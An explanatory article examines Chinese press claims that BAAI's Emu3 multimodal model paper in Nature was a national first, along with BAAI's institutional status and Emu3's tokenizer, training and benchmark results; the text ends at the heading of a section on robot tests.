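# Emu3 in Nature: the claim of a first for Chinese AI research institutions

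## What Nature published and what was claimed

*Nature* published "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models" online on 28 or 29 January 2026, depending on the time zone. The paper describes Emu3, an artificial intelligence model that uses one method to interpret and produce text, images and video. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI; Zhiyuan in Chinese), a state-backed non-profit research institute, developed Emu3. Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026) counts the paper among the university's own for those two days. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a newsletter edition based on an interview with the institute's chairman, dates it to February, when Chinese newspapers were reporting it.

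Those newspapers presented the paper as a national milestone. In *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑”*, published in the state newspaper Guangming Daily, Jin Haotian (晋浩天, 2026) called it the first original large-model result led by a Chinese research institution to appear in *Nature*'s main journal. Several qualifiers narrow that claim. Other outlets also reported a first, but they kept some of the qualifiers and changed others, so the reports differ on what Emu3 was first at.

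### The terms

"Large model" translates the Chinese *da moxing*. It means a neural network with very many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a broad range of training data, like the models behind ChatGPT. Some reports also use the term for a big network built for a single scientific job, such as forecasting the weather, but others do not. A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, in Emu3's case text, images and video.

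Models of this sort process data as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. In the interview that Geopolitechs carries, BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, explains that in language a token can be a word, a phrase, a root, a punctuation mark or a marker the designers invented. Pictures and video need an extra component, a tokenizer, to turn them into sequences of tokens and back again. Describing Emu for newspaper readers, Huang told Jin that it converts everything it handles into "digital building blocks" and that its task is always to predict the next block, as in the game where each player continues the previous player's song lyric.

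That task is next-token prediction. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model treats the probability of the whole as a product of steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. Training adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. An autoregressive model generates new sequences by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating the step. The formula doesn't require tokens to stand for words, and Emu3 relies on this. When BAAI released the model in October 2024, its director Wang Zhongyuan said, in CGTN's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024), that the institute had turned video, images and text into discrete tokens and trained a single transformer from scratch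 on mixed sequences of them. A transformer is the type of network that nearly all large language models use; it computes how any two tokens in a sequence relate to each other.

Most image and video generators at the time instead used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Huang compares this to ink dispersing in water, run backwards. Hua Ling (华凌, 2024), reporting on the release for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily in *原生多模态世界模型Emu3发布*, wrote that diffusion models still dominated multimodal generation, while image understanding relied on "compositional" methods, which join separate components, typically an image encoder and a language model. Hua added that next-token prediction had not yet been proven outside language. Emu3 is technically interesting because it handles both generation and understanding without diffusion or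 compositional methods.

A preprint is a paper posted publicly before any journal has reviewed it, and BAAI posted one on Emu3 in 2024. Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by outside experts before a journal accepts it. *Nature* published the paper fifteen months after the model's release, a long time in this field. The main journal is the weekly *Nature* itself. Its publisher also runs many sister titles, such as *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which have their own editors and standards. Chinese writers add the word *zhengkan*, "main journal", to show that they mean the weekly. The distinction matters here because an earlier large-model paper in a sister title would not contradict a claim about the main journal.

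### The competing wordings

Jin's version appeared on 10 February. The same month, the technology outlet Zhidx claimed that BAAI was the second Chinese large-model team to publish in *Nature*, after the company DeepSeek, and that the paper was China's first there on multimodal large models. BAAI's annual conference in June prompted two more versions of the claim, one in Leiphone's conference report, *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), and the other in *对话智源王仲远*, an article and interview by Dong Yuqing (董雨晴, 2026) for the news site iFeng.

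| Source and date | Rank | Whose work | What kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, 10 February 2026 | First | Led by a Chinese research institution | Original large-model result |
| Zhidx, February 2026 | Second, after DeepSeek | A Chinese large-model team | Any paper |
| Zhidx, February 2026 | First | Anyone in China | Paper on multimodal large models |
| Geopolitechs, 2026 | Second, after DeepSeek | A Chinese large-model research team | Any work |
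| Geopolitechs, 2026 | First | A research institute in China | Any paper |
| Leiphone, 13 June 2026 | First | Led by a Chinese research institution | Large-model result |
| Dong, 18 June 2026 | Second, after DeepSeek | Anyone in China | Large-model paper |
| Dong, 18 June 2026 | First | Completed independently by a domestic research institution | "Result", with no kind given |

Jin, Leiphone, Geopolitechs and Dong all state the milestone in their own narration rather than quoting BAAI, though the institute may well have supplied some of the wording. Immediately afterwards, Dong quotes a much more modest remark from Wang Zhongyuan, that the publication represents the academic world's endorsement of BAAI's technical route.

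A claim that a paper is the first of its kind is true only if the paper belongs to the class the claim describes and no earlier paper does. Adding a qualifying word narrows the class, which makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier.

Jin's "led" and Dong's "completed independently" set different conditions. BAAI led the work if it had the main part in it, however many partners it had. It completed the work independently only if no partner contributed anything substantial. Dong's version is therefore harder for the Emu3 paper to satisfy, but fewer earlier papers could disprove it. If another Chinese institute had already led a large-model paper in *Nature* with help from a company, Jin's claim would be false, but Dong's could still be true.

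Published accounts differ on whose paper it is. Peking University's notice credits Emu3 to "Huang Tiejun from the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and his team", meaning the university's own institute, and does not mention BAAI. Huang, a leading author, is both a professor at the university and the chairman of BAAI, so the notice does not contradict the newspapers, but someone who read only the notice would take Emu3 for a university's achievement. Dong does not say whether "independently" refers to the people who did the work or to the organisations that funded and ran it, so it is unclear whether Huang's university post counts against the claim.

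The claim depends most on the words "research institution". Without them it fails on the reports' own account, since Zhidx, Geopolitechs and Dong all place DeepSeek ahead of BAAI. The Chinese term *keyan jigou* means a body whose main business is research, which excludes DeepSeek because it is a company. The term sometimes includes universities and sometimes does not. If universities count, an earlier large-model paper from any Chinese university could mean BAAI was not first. Otherwise, only papers from other institutes matter.

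Leiphone's sentence is almost the same as Jin's but omits the word "original". With that word, one could set aside an earlier paper that only applied or adapted somebody else's large model, which would count under Leiphone's wording. Jin's wording also requires Emu3 itself to be original. Jin traces the idea of the model to OpenAI, the American company that in 2018 began training its GPT models to predict the next word, and reports that Huang's team conjectured that the same approach would extend to images and video. Defending "original" therefore means counting the extension of a known method to new kinds of data as original work, which is reasonable but not something Leiphone's wording requires.

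The largest change is the loss of "large model". Geopolitechs writes that a domestic research institute had never before had a paper in the journal's main edition, which as written covers every science. Peking University lists three other papers that its researchers had in *Nature* within the same 48 hours as Emu3, on the protein that transports bile acids in the human body, a flexible chip for wearable health monitors, and a 78-qubit quantum processor. Any paper of that kind from an earlier year would refute the claim if it came from a Chinese research institute. The newsletter's author may have expected readers to carry "large-model" over from the previous clause, which is about large-model teams. Dong's "first result completed independently" also depends on the surrounding text, since no one could mean that a Chinese institution had never before finished anything by itself. But Dong's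 clause makes no sense alone, so readers have to look to the context, while they can easily take the Geopolitechs clause as it stands, as a much broader claim.

Zhidx instead limited the claim by type of model, adding the word "multimodal". This excludes text-only models, including DeepSeek's, so Zhidx could claim a first for China without restricting who did the work. But the comparison then includes companies and universities, and an earlier *Nature* paper on a multimodal large model from any of them would disprove the claim.

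The claim that BAAI is "second after DeepSeek" sounds more modest than the claim of a first, but it is easier to disprove because it requires exactly one predecessor. It also depends on what is being counted. Zhidx counts teams, Geopolitechs counts the times a Chinese large-model team has published in *Nature*, and Dong counts papers. If DeepSeek had published there twice, BAAI would still be the second team, but its paper would be the third. The vagueness of "large model" also affects this claim most, since each single-purpose scientific model that is included may push BAAI further down the list.

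Some of the firsts claimed in these reports are technical. According to Jin, Huang said that Emu3 was the first to systematically connect a multimodal model's understanding with its generation, using one simple modelling approach. Dong and Leiphone both describe Emu3 and its successor, Emu3.5, as the world's first native multimodal world model. A world model is meant to predict how a situation or physical scene will develop. Both claims are of technical priority over every laboratory in the world, and whether they are true does not depend on *Nature* having accepted the paper.

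There has also been some confusion about whether *Nature* published work on Emu3 or on its successor, Emu3.5, which BAAI released in October 2025. Leiphone links the January paper to Emu3.5 in one passage and to Emu3 in another. Huang writes in Geopolitechs that the published work dates from 2024 and is based on the initial version of Emu3. The journal's reviewers therefore did not assess the abilities that BAAI reports for Emu3.5, such as predicting the next state of a scene as well as the next token.

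## What kind of institution BAAI is and who led the work

BAAI is what Chinese officials call a "new-type" or "new-style" research and development institution, rather than a university, a company or one of the older state research institutes. The Ministry of Science and Technology defined the category in 2019 in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Under this definition, such a body is legally independent and mainly engages in scientific research, technological innovation and R&D services. It has several kinds of investor, operates on market lines and hires flexibly, and its overseers have to keep it from expanding into other fields. A body that meets this definition is a research institution even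 on the strict reading of *keyan jigou*, which leaves out companies and universities.

Research institutes in China, like universities and hospitals, tend to be "public institutions", non-profit bodies that government departments create and lead. The institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research organisation, are typical of this older kind. CSET explains the new type as a response to the trouble state-run laboratories had turning research into commercial products. The new institutions have income besides government funding, and their researchers may profit from their own inventions. The two types overlap, because the ministry also allows a new-type institution to register as a public institution.

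### Founders, legal form and money

The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the government of Haidian, the district where Peking University and many technology companies are based, founded BAAI in November 2018. An anonymous attendee at BAAI's first global conference described it in ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) as the body meant to carry out the Zhiyuan Action Plan, the city's plan for AI. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that BAAI brought together Peking University, Tsinghua University and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Meituan. *AI Politics Is Local*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, adds that BAAI was to be an experimental hub between academia and business, with funding and data from the government.

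*Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) reports that the city has created four new AI institutes, including BAAI and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a comparable body. An earlier large-model paper in *Nature* led by any of these institutes would refute the claim of a first.

Descriptions of BAAI's status seem to conflict. In March 2025 the institute called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution", in the wording of ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, translated the phrase as "non-governmental, non-profit", but a few months earlier it had called BAAI "state-backed" in Jiang's *Beijing AI academy launches new multimodal model in 'largest tech contribution'*. "Private" and "non-governmental" are probably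 two translations of *minban*, the first word in the Chinese name for a privately run non-enterprise unit, one of the legal forms open to new-type institutions. CSET notes that such units normally receive no government money, so BAAI is unusual if it has this form, because a city government founded and supports it. In that case, "state-backed" would accurately describe its origins and funding, and "private" its legal form.

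It is less clear how much the state contributes. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's 2026 budget is 10.34 billion yuan, 8.9 per cent more than the year before. The commission attributes the increase partly to greater support for new-type institutions, which it is responsible for setting up and managing. But the budget has no separate figure for BAAI, and BAAI isn't one of the 19 subordinate units that the commission funds directly as part of its own organisation.

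An early programme gives a rough idea of BAAI's scale. In 2019 it undertook to support 100 AI scientists a year until 2021, with more than 500,000 yuan each, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). That makes at least 50 million yuan a year, or about 7.5 million dollars, excluding BAAI's own staff and computing costs. By late 2021, in a count now five years old, BAAI had more than 160 full-time research and engineering staff and 94 part-time "BAAI scholars", according to the Beijing Municipal Government.

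### From WuDao to AI agents

BAAI first became widely known for WuDao, a series of large models. WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although a higher parameter count doesn't by itself make a better model. It was released in 2021, not 2022 as some accounts say. Newspapers covered the release that June, and when BAAI turned three that November, the Beijing Municipal Government listed a trillion-parameter WuDao among its achievements. The city called it China's first homegrown model of that size, so claims of a qualified first accompanied BAAI's work well before Emu3. BAAI also aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions by 2028, ten years after its founding.

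Several of the people who built WuDao have since left to run AI start-ups, as Jiang reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*. BAAI gives most of its work away. By March 2025 it had released around 200 models for others to download and modify, and it said they had been downloaded nearly 600 million times, according to Chen in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*.

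Some of BAAI's newest work is closer to a company's products. At its conference in June 2026, BAAI presented four agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, Zheng Cuiying (郑萃颖, 2026) describes one that BAAI developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital to help diagnose heart disease from magnetic resonance scans. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, said it was as accurate as the hospital's leading heart specialists. Another agent helps researchers with everything from searching the literature to writing the paper, and a third is a personal assistant for ordinary users. This work doesn't make BAAI a company, since the ministry's definition covers technological innovation as well as research, but the distinction between a research institution and a company is less clear than the newspapers' wording suggests.

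### The US Entity List

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, effective 25 March 2025. The list names foreign organisations and people that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy, and it restricts what others may supply to them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the department accuses BAAI and a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of acquiring and trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation. It alleges that they developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

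The bureau gives these grounds for the two organisations jointly, so it is unclear whether it holds BAAI responsible for the models, the chips or both. It lists addresses for them on the same floor of one Beijing building but does not explain how they are connected. It does not name a specific model, contract or military customer.

BAAI said the decision had no factual basis and demanded its withdrawal. According to Chen, it pointed out that its research is open to everybody, and Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, adds that it cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety. Openness doesn't really answer the accusation, since an institute can publish most of its work and still do some for the military. But the bureau published no evidence that outsiders could check, so the public documents don't show which side is right.

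Under the listing, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an item subject to US export rules needs a licence if BAAI is a party to the transaction, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The rules cover goods, software and technology, and for BAAI they also cover certain products made outside the United States. For an institute that trains large models, the main effect will be on access to advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the committee of US departments that controls the list adds organisations by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

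The rule does not limit what BAAI may publish or release, and *Nature* published the Emu3 paper ten months after the listing. Huang Tiejun says the work dates from 2024, before the restrictions applied, so the paper is no evidence of how well BAAI has coped with them.

### Huang's case for institutes

In the interview carried by Geopolitechs, Huang, BAAI's chairman, argues that an institute like his can do what universities and companies do not. He says university researchers have the ability, but a complete working system takes a team, money and time. A professor has to find the money before assembling the team, and after a year of that the technical direction may already have changed. Companies have the means, but he considers them too pragmatic. He says they are generally unwilling to spend heavily on trial and error when nobody has fully tested a technical path, and prefer to turn other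 people's proven methods into products. BAAI had fairly stable funding and teams, so once its people agreed that next-token prediction could handle every kind of data, they could build the model, and companies would follow later with far more money.

The part about stable funding fits the city's stated policy. The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) says the city gives its ten new-type institutions long-term support and more freedom than usual in choosing research topics and spending funds, and evaluates them by milestones over long periods. The government is praising its own programme, but it describes the conditions Huang says BAAI needed.

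His view of universities also holds up fairly well. In the preprint *Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need*, Xinlong Wang and colleagues (2024) compare Emu3 with other video generators, including Open-Sora-Plan, which a Peking University laboratory built with a company, Tuzhan AI. On VBench, a standard test for text-to-video models, Open-Sora-Plan scored 78.0 and Emu3 81.0. A university group could therefore produce a complete system not far behind BAAI's. However, it had a company's help, and it used diffusion, which most of the field already relied on, whereas Huang's point was about unproven methods.

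His view of companies is weaker, because several of them had tried the same approach before BAAI. OpenAI's first DALL-E and Google's Parti generated images by predicting tokens, and Google's VideoPoet did so for video. Meta trained two models, CM3Leon and Chameleon, on mixed sequences of image and text tokens, and it published Chameleon only months before Emu3. Wang and colleagues discuss all five and argue that such models either performed worse than specialised ones or needed additional parts. VideoPoet, for example, worked in two stages and used a separate text encoder. If they are right, BAAI got further with this approach than the companies had. That would be a considerable achievement, but it doesn't show that companies had avoided the risk.

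The history of the method also counts against Huang's argument. He calls the transformer one of two indispensable components of the path to general AI, but researchers at a company, Google, invented it in 2017. He dates the decisive breakthrough to 2018, when OpenAI trained the first GPT. OpenAI fits his argument better because it was still a non-profit then, though private donors funded it rather than a city.

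DeepSeek is a less clear case. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had commented that DeepSeek's model showed no new scientific progress. In his interview, Huang objects that this judges technological innovation by the standards of traditional science, so he does credit a company with real innovation. He could still reply that DeepSeek improved on a path that others had opened. Mu-ming Poo, academic director of a brain science centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed DeepSeek's rise in an interview that CSET translated, and a heading there includes the phrase "going from 1 to 100", at unprecedented speed. In Chinese debates about innovation, that phrase means developing something that already exists, while "zero to one", which Huang uses for the breakthrough of 2018, means inventing it. On that view DeepSeek is an exceptionally fast follower and doesn't contradict Huang's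 generalisation. The transformer is a stronger counterexample, because a company invented it.

### Who led the work

The 2024 preprint lists Xinlong Wang as project lead, followed by 21 contributors, eight of them marked as core contributors with equal shares in the work, and three senior leads: Wang Zhongyuan, Yonghua Lin and Huang. The list does not give employers, so it does not show how much of the work each institution did. But BAAI led the work in any ordinary sense. Two of the three senior leads are its director and its chairman, and it released the model under its own name. Jiang reported that Wang Zhongyuan called the model the institute's "largest technological contribution in recent years".

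The journal version may credit more people than the preprint. According to Huang, it adds tests on robotic manipulation, and the people who ran them may now be listed as authors.

Peking University credits Emu3 to Huang "and his team", but the preprint lists him as one of three senior leads and someone else as head of the project. The university's notice credits nearly all its papers to a professor, a school or institute, and "his team", so this is probably a stock phrase rather than a considered judgement about who did what.

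Double credit of this kind follows from the way BAAI works. Its part-time scholars have their main jobs elsewhere, and Huang, then its director, said in 2019 that BAAI supported key researchers while protecting the rights and interests of existing universities, institutes and companies, Huanqiu reported. A university can presumably go on counting the papers of professors who work part-time at BAAI. In 2021 the city government credited BAAI with having "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers, a wording that lets other institutions claim the same ones.

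The part of Jin's claim that says a Chinese research institution "led" the work holds whether or not universities count as research institutions. If they do, it holds whether the credit for leading goes to BAAI or to Peking University. If they don't, it holds only if BAAI led, and the contributor list and the release both point to BAAI.

"Completed independently", Dong's wording, is harder to defend. BAAI may have been the only organisation involved, since the preprint names no partner institution, but not everyone worked solely for BAAI, since Huang also has his university post. BAAI used other people's technology too. Wang and colleagues took the basic architecture from models such as Meta's Llama 2 and the text tokenizer from Alibaba's Qwen. They based their vision tokenizer on one from Sber, the Russian bank, and trained it partly on a video collection from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.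 They also used OpenAI's GPT-4V to produce about a million image captions, which helped train their own captioning model. Borrowing on this scale is normal in AI research and doesn't diminish BAAI's leading role, but it means that "independently" poorly describes how large models are built.

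## What Emu3 is and what its experiments showed

BAAI designed Emu3 to do the work of both diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, and the compositional systems that interpreted pictures. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, a paper mainly from Meta, set out how diffusion models learn. In training, each picture x₀ is mixed with random noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

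xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from about 1 to about 0, so the picture gradually disappears into the noise. The network receives the noisy picture, usually with a caption, and estimates the added noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate. Making a new picture typically takes 250 denoising steps. The picture consists of continuous values throughout, with no fixed vocabulary. A separate text encoder usually turns the prompt into numbers for the network.

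In a compositional system such as LLaVA, the image encoder was usually a version of CLIP, a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images. The encoder turned a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). The language model took those vectors and the user's question as input and produced text, so the system could describe pictures but not generate them.

### Earlier attempts at a single model

Before Emu3, BAAI tried twice to combine the two abilities, working with researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities. The first model, described in *Emu* (2023), had 14 billion parameters and consisted largely of existing parts: a CLIP-type encoder, Meta's language model LLaMA and, for generating images, Stable Diffusion. It predicted the next element in a sequence of text and images, choosing a token from a vocabulary for text but estimating a vector of continuous values for images, which Stable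 Diffusion turned into a picture.

Sun, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners*, presented the second version, Emu2, which had 37 billion parameters. It had a simpler link between the encoder and the language model, and it represented each image in pretraining by 64 vectors. Its image decoder came from SDXL, a newer Stable Diffusion model. Both versions predicted the next element, as a language model does, but needed a diffusion model to generate images.

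Meta's Chameleon, from May 2024, came closer to what BAAI wanted. It turned each image into 1,024 discrete tokens, and Meta trained one transformer from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed data, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024). It needed no diffusion model, but its pictures were poor. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects, colours and positions the prompt asks for, Chameleon scored 0.39 and SDXL 0.55, in figures Zhou and colleagues collected. Chameleon was also weak at answering questions about images and didn't handle video. It was unclear whether discrete tokens were the wrong format for pictures or could be made to work better.

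### Turning pictures and video into tokens

Emu3's tokenizer divides an image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each square by one token. An encoder network first computes a vector for each square, using neighbouring parts of the picture as well as the square itself. The tokenizer then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 32,768 vectors, and the token is the number of that entry. A decoder network turns the entries back into pixels.

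Emu3's tokenizer represents each 8-by-8-pixel square of an image as one token, so a 512-by-512-pixel image takes 4,096 tokens. For video, it also compresses time by a factor of four, so four frames of that size together take 4,096 tokens. Xinlong Wang and colleagues explain in the Emu3 preprint that they added layers to an existing image tokenizer so that it could process successive frames together.

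This compression loses a lot of information. A choice among 32,768 entries carries 15 bits, while 64 pixels in ordinary 24-bit colour take up 1,536 bits, about a hundred times as many. To measure the loss, the team rebuilt 3,172 videos from their tokens. At 512 by 512 pixels, the rebuilt videos had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 per cent of the full brightness range. The tokenizer limits the quality of Emu3's pictures because the transformer can only choose among tokens and cannot edit pixels directly.

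### One transformer and one objective

The transformer has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers and follows the design of an ordinary language model. The main change is a larger vocabulary of 184,622 tokens, including visual tokens. Unlike Emu and Emu2, Emu3 did not start from a pretrained language model.

Each training example is laid out like a document. The caption comes first, followed by a short plain-text note of the resolution and, for video, the frame rate and duration. Then come the visual tokens, with markers at the end of each line and each frame. Predicting this sequence from left to right teaches the model to generate what a caption describes. In some examples the caption instead comes after the picture, so the same task teaches the model to describe pictures.

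Emu3 models an image's visual tokens line by line, an approach BAAI had previously avoided. In *Emu*, its researchers called this order counter-intuitive and said that it had not worked well, perhaps because a picture has two dimensions and no natural reading order. Emu3 omits the special network they had added to get around the problem.

Training raises the probability of the correct next token by minimising the usual language-model loss, with one adjustment:

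L = − Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is 1 for a text token and 0.5 for a visual token. The lower weight reduces how much pictures dominate the loss. With it, a picture of 4,096 tokens counts for about twenty times as much as a caption of 100, instead of about forty times. The first Emu needed two losses, one for choosing words and one for estimating image vectors.

Pretraining had two stages. In the first, the model trained only on text and images, in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens, enough for one picture and about a thousand tokens of text. In the second, BAAI added video and raised the limit to 131,072 tokens to make room for it. Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second is 120 frames, or 30 groups of four. At 4,096 tokens per group, that takes 122,880 tokens.

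Emu3 contains neither CLIP nor a diffusion model, but it was trained partly on the output of systems that do. The team generated most of the image captions with a model it had built from Emu2, which has a CLIP encoder, and captioned the videos with a related model. Some of the training images were also AI-generated.

### Two versions for two jobs

After pretraining, BAAI trained the model further in two separate directions. To improve generation, it continued next-token training on high-quality images and videos, counting only errors on visual tokens, and raised the image resolution from 512 to 720 pixels. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between its outputs. The model produced eight to ten candidates for each prompt, and three people rated them for visual appeal and how well they matched the prompt. Training then made the model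 more likely to produce the best candidate and less likely to produce the worst.

Xinlong Wang and colleagues report that people preferred the results after DPO, both in quality and in how well they followed the prompt, but most of the automatic scores fell. GenEval, for example, went from 0.66 to 0.64. The authors suggest that their raters cared about overall beauty, which the automatic tests don't measure.

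To improve understanding, BAAI went back to the pretrained model and trained it on images paired with text, this time ignoring errors on visual tokens. A final round used questions and answers about images. The scores below therefore come from two versions of Emu3, one for generating and one for answering questions. Both share the same architecture and pretraining, which is a simplification compared with SDXL and LLaVA, but the experiments do not show a single finished model that reaches all the scores.

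### What one picture costs

Emu3 generates one token at a time, so a 512 by 512 picture takes 4,096 steps, plus a few dozen for the line markers, against 250 for a typical diffusion model. Both usually use classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without it or with a description of what to avoid, and exaggerates the difference. The sample code for Emu3 on Alibaba Cloud's developer site lists "bad anatomy" and "extra digit" among the features to avoid. With guidance, the picture takes more than 8,000 calculations, against 500 for diffusion.

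The difference in computation is smaller than these counts suggest. A diffusion step processes the whole picture, while Emu3 adds one token per step and can reuse stored results from earlier steps. The waiting time is a bigger problem, because each step can begin only after the previous one finishes. An early reader commented on the preprint's page at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that next-token prediction was great but "really slow".

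BAAI's larger successor, Emu3.5, needs only 1,024 steps for a picture of the same size, but *ScanAR* (2026) reports that generating it still takes 64.6 seconds, or 4.7 seconds with a method that generates many tokens in parallel. Five seconds of video at 512 by 512 pixels would take Emu3 more than 120,000 steps.

### Image generation

The main results in the 2024 preprint compare Emu3 with three specialised systems: SDXL for images, LLaVA-1.6 for understanding and Open-Sora 1.2 for video. All three have open weights, which anyone can download. SDXL was 14 months old when the preprint appeared.

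| Test | Emu3 | Main baseline | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, original prompts | 0.54 | SDXL 0.55 | Stable Diffusion 3, 0.74 |
| GenEval, prompts rewritten for Emu3 | 0.66 | SDXL 0.55 (original prompts) | Stable Diffusion 3, 0.74 |
| DPG-Bench, long prompts | 80.6 | SDXL 74.7 | Playground v3, 87.0 |
| Image understanding, average of 12 tests | 62.1 | LLaVA-1.6, 61.7 | Not compared |
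| VBench, video | 81.0 | Open-Sora 1.2, 79.8 | Gen-3, 82.3 |

Emu3 and SDXL score almost the same on GenEval when both use the test's own short prompts. Emu3 leads only when OpenAI's GPT-4V has expanded its prompts into longer descriptions, and SDXL was not given expanded prompts. The team argues that short prompts understate Emu3's ability because it was trained on long synthetic captions. That is plausible, but the rewriting itself accounts for part of the gain. Emu3's score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.17 to 0.49 with the expanded prompts, probably because GPT-4V described a layout that the original prompts had only implied.

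DPG-Bench gives better evidence for Emu3, because its prompts are already long and every model receives the same ones. Emu3 beat SDXL by six points and came within three points of OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Three people also rated each model's pictures for 100 prompts, and Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and about the same as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. The sample is small, but the ranking agrees with DPG-Bench.

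Emu3 did less well on FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs; lower scores are better. Emu3 scored 12.8, much better than the 26.7 of Chameleon, the earlier token-based model, but worse than the 11.6 of BAAI's own first Emu, which used Stable Diffusion to generate its pictures. The best score in the preprint's table is 6.8, for the model that Zhou and colleagues built.

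Emu3 also had a size advantage over SDXL, with 8 billion parameters to SDXL's 3.5 billion, as another commenter at Hugging Face noted. The commenter added that FLUX, a newer diffusion model, would have been harder to beat. Even so, Emu3 scored 0.54 on GenEval and Chameleon 0.39, both with original prompts. Both models use discrete tokens, so the result answers a question Chameleon had left open by showing that discrete tokens were not the whole problem.

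### Image understanding

Emu3's reported average of 62.1 covers twelve tests, ranging from reading text in pictures to answering university-level questions about diagrams. The same average for LLaVA-1.6, in its version with a 7-billion-parameter language model, is 61.7. The averages are close, but some individual scores differ widely. Emu3 was ahead on only four tests, but it led by about 15 points on OCRBench, which tests reading, and 14 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. LLaVA-1.6 was ahead on the other eight, including by nine points on MMBench, a broad test.

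The average leaves out three tests listed in the preprint, and Emu3 won all of them, so the choice of tests did not favour it. For two of the three, however, Emu3 had been trained on images from the related training sets and LLaVA-1.6 had not. Emu3's question-and-answer data also came from a newer collection, released with a later LLaVA model. Some of Emu3's strength may therefore come from better training data rather than its design.

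Emu3 reached this level without a CLIP encoder or a ready-made language model. Earlier models without an encoder had mostly done worse. Chameleon's 34-billion-parameter version scored 69.6 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Emu3, with less than a quarter of the parameters, scored 75.1, and LLaVA-1.6 scored 81.8. The team says such a model can be comparable to encoder-based ones, which is fair for the average score. The team also makes the stronger claim that Emu3 surpasses LLaVA-1.6, but this is based on a lead of less than half a point in that average.

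### Video, and the disagreement over Kling and Gen-3

Xinlong Wang and colleagues compared Emu3's video generation with that of 13 diffusion models on VBench, which rates clips on 16 dimensions, such as smoothness of motion and whether the right objects appear. Emu3 came fifth of the 14 with 80.96 points, ahead of Open-Sora 1.2 with 79.76. Its clips had by far the most movement, but it came last at showing people performing the action in the prompt, where it scored 77.7 and every other model scored at least 86.

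Two commercial systems scored higher than Emu3 overall: Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, with 81.85, and Gen-3, from the American company Runway, with 82.32. The article on Alibaba Cloud's developer site, which covered the release in October 2024, correctly put Emu3 behind both, but Zhidx wrote in its 2026 report on the *Nature* paper that Emu3 had beaten them.

The 2024 scores contradict Zhidx. The preprint gives separate results for 11 of the 16 dimensions, and Emu3 leads both rivals on two of them. It leads by a wide margin on the amount of movement, but by less than a tenth of a point over Kling on background consistency. A writer who looked only at those two results could have been misled. The journal version might contain a new comparison, but Huang says the work dates from 2024. Unless the team retested the models, Zhidx is wrong about the overall result.

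The VBench score also reflects the work of two networks besides the transformer. Before the evaluation, the team ran the clips through one network to steady them and another to enlarge them fourfold, according to an appendix. It developed the steadying network from a component of Stable Video Diffusion, though not the part that removes noise. In the preprint, the team treats VideoPoet's second, refining stage as a drawback, but Emu3's own clips were also refined before scoring. The team gives no score for the untreated clips, so it is unknown how much this added to the total.

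Emu3 can also continue an existing video. Given two seconds of video, it predicts the tokens for the next two, and the team repeated this to extend clips by eight seconds. The preprint gives examples of these continuations but no measurements. The examples are weak evidence that Emu3 is a world model, as Dong and Leiphone call it, because a continuation can look convincing and still get the physics wrong.

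### The robot test

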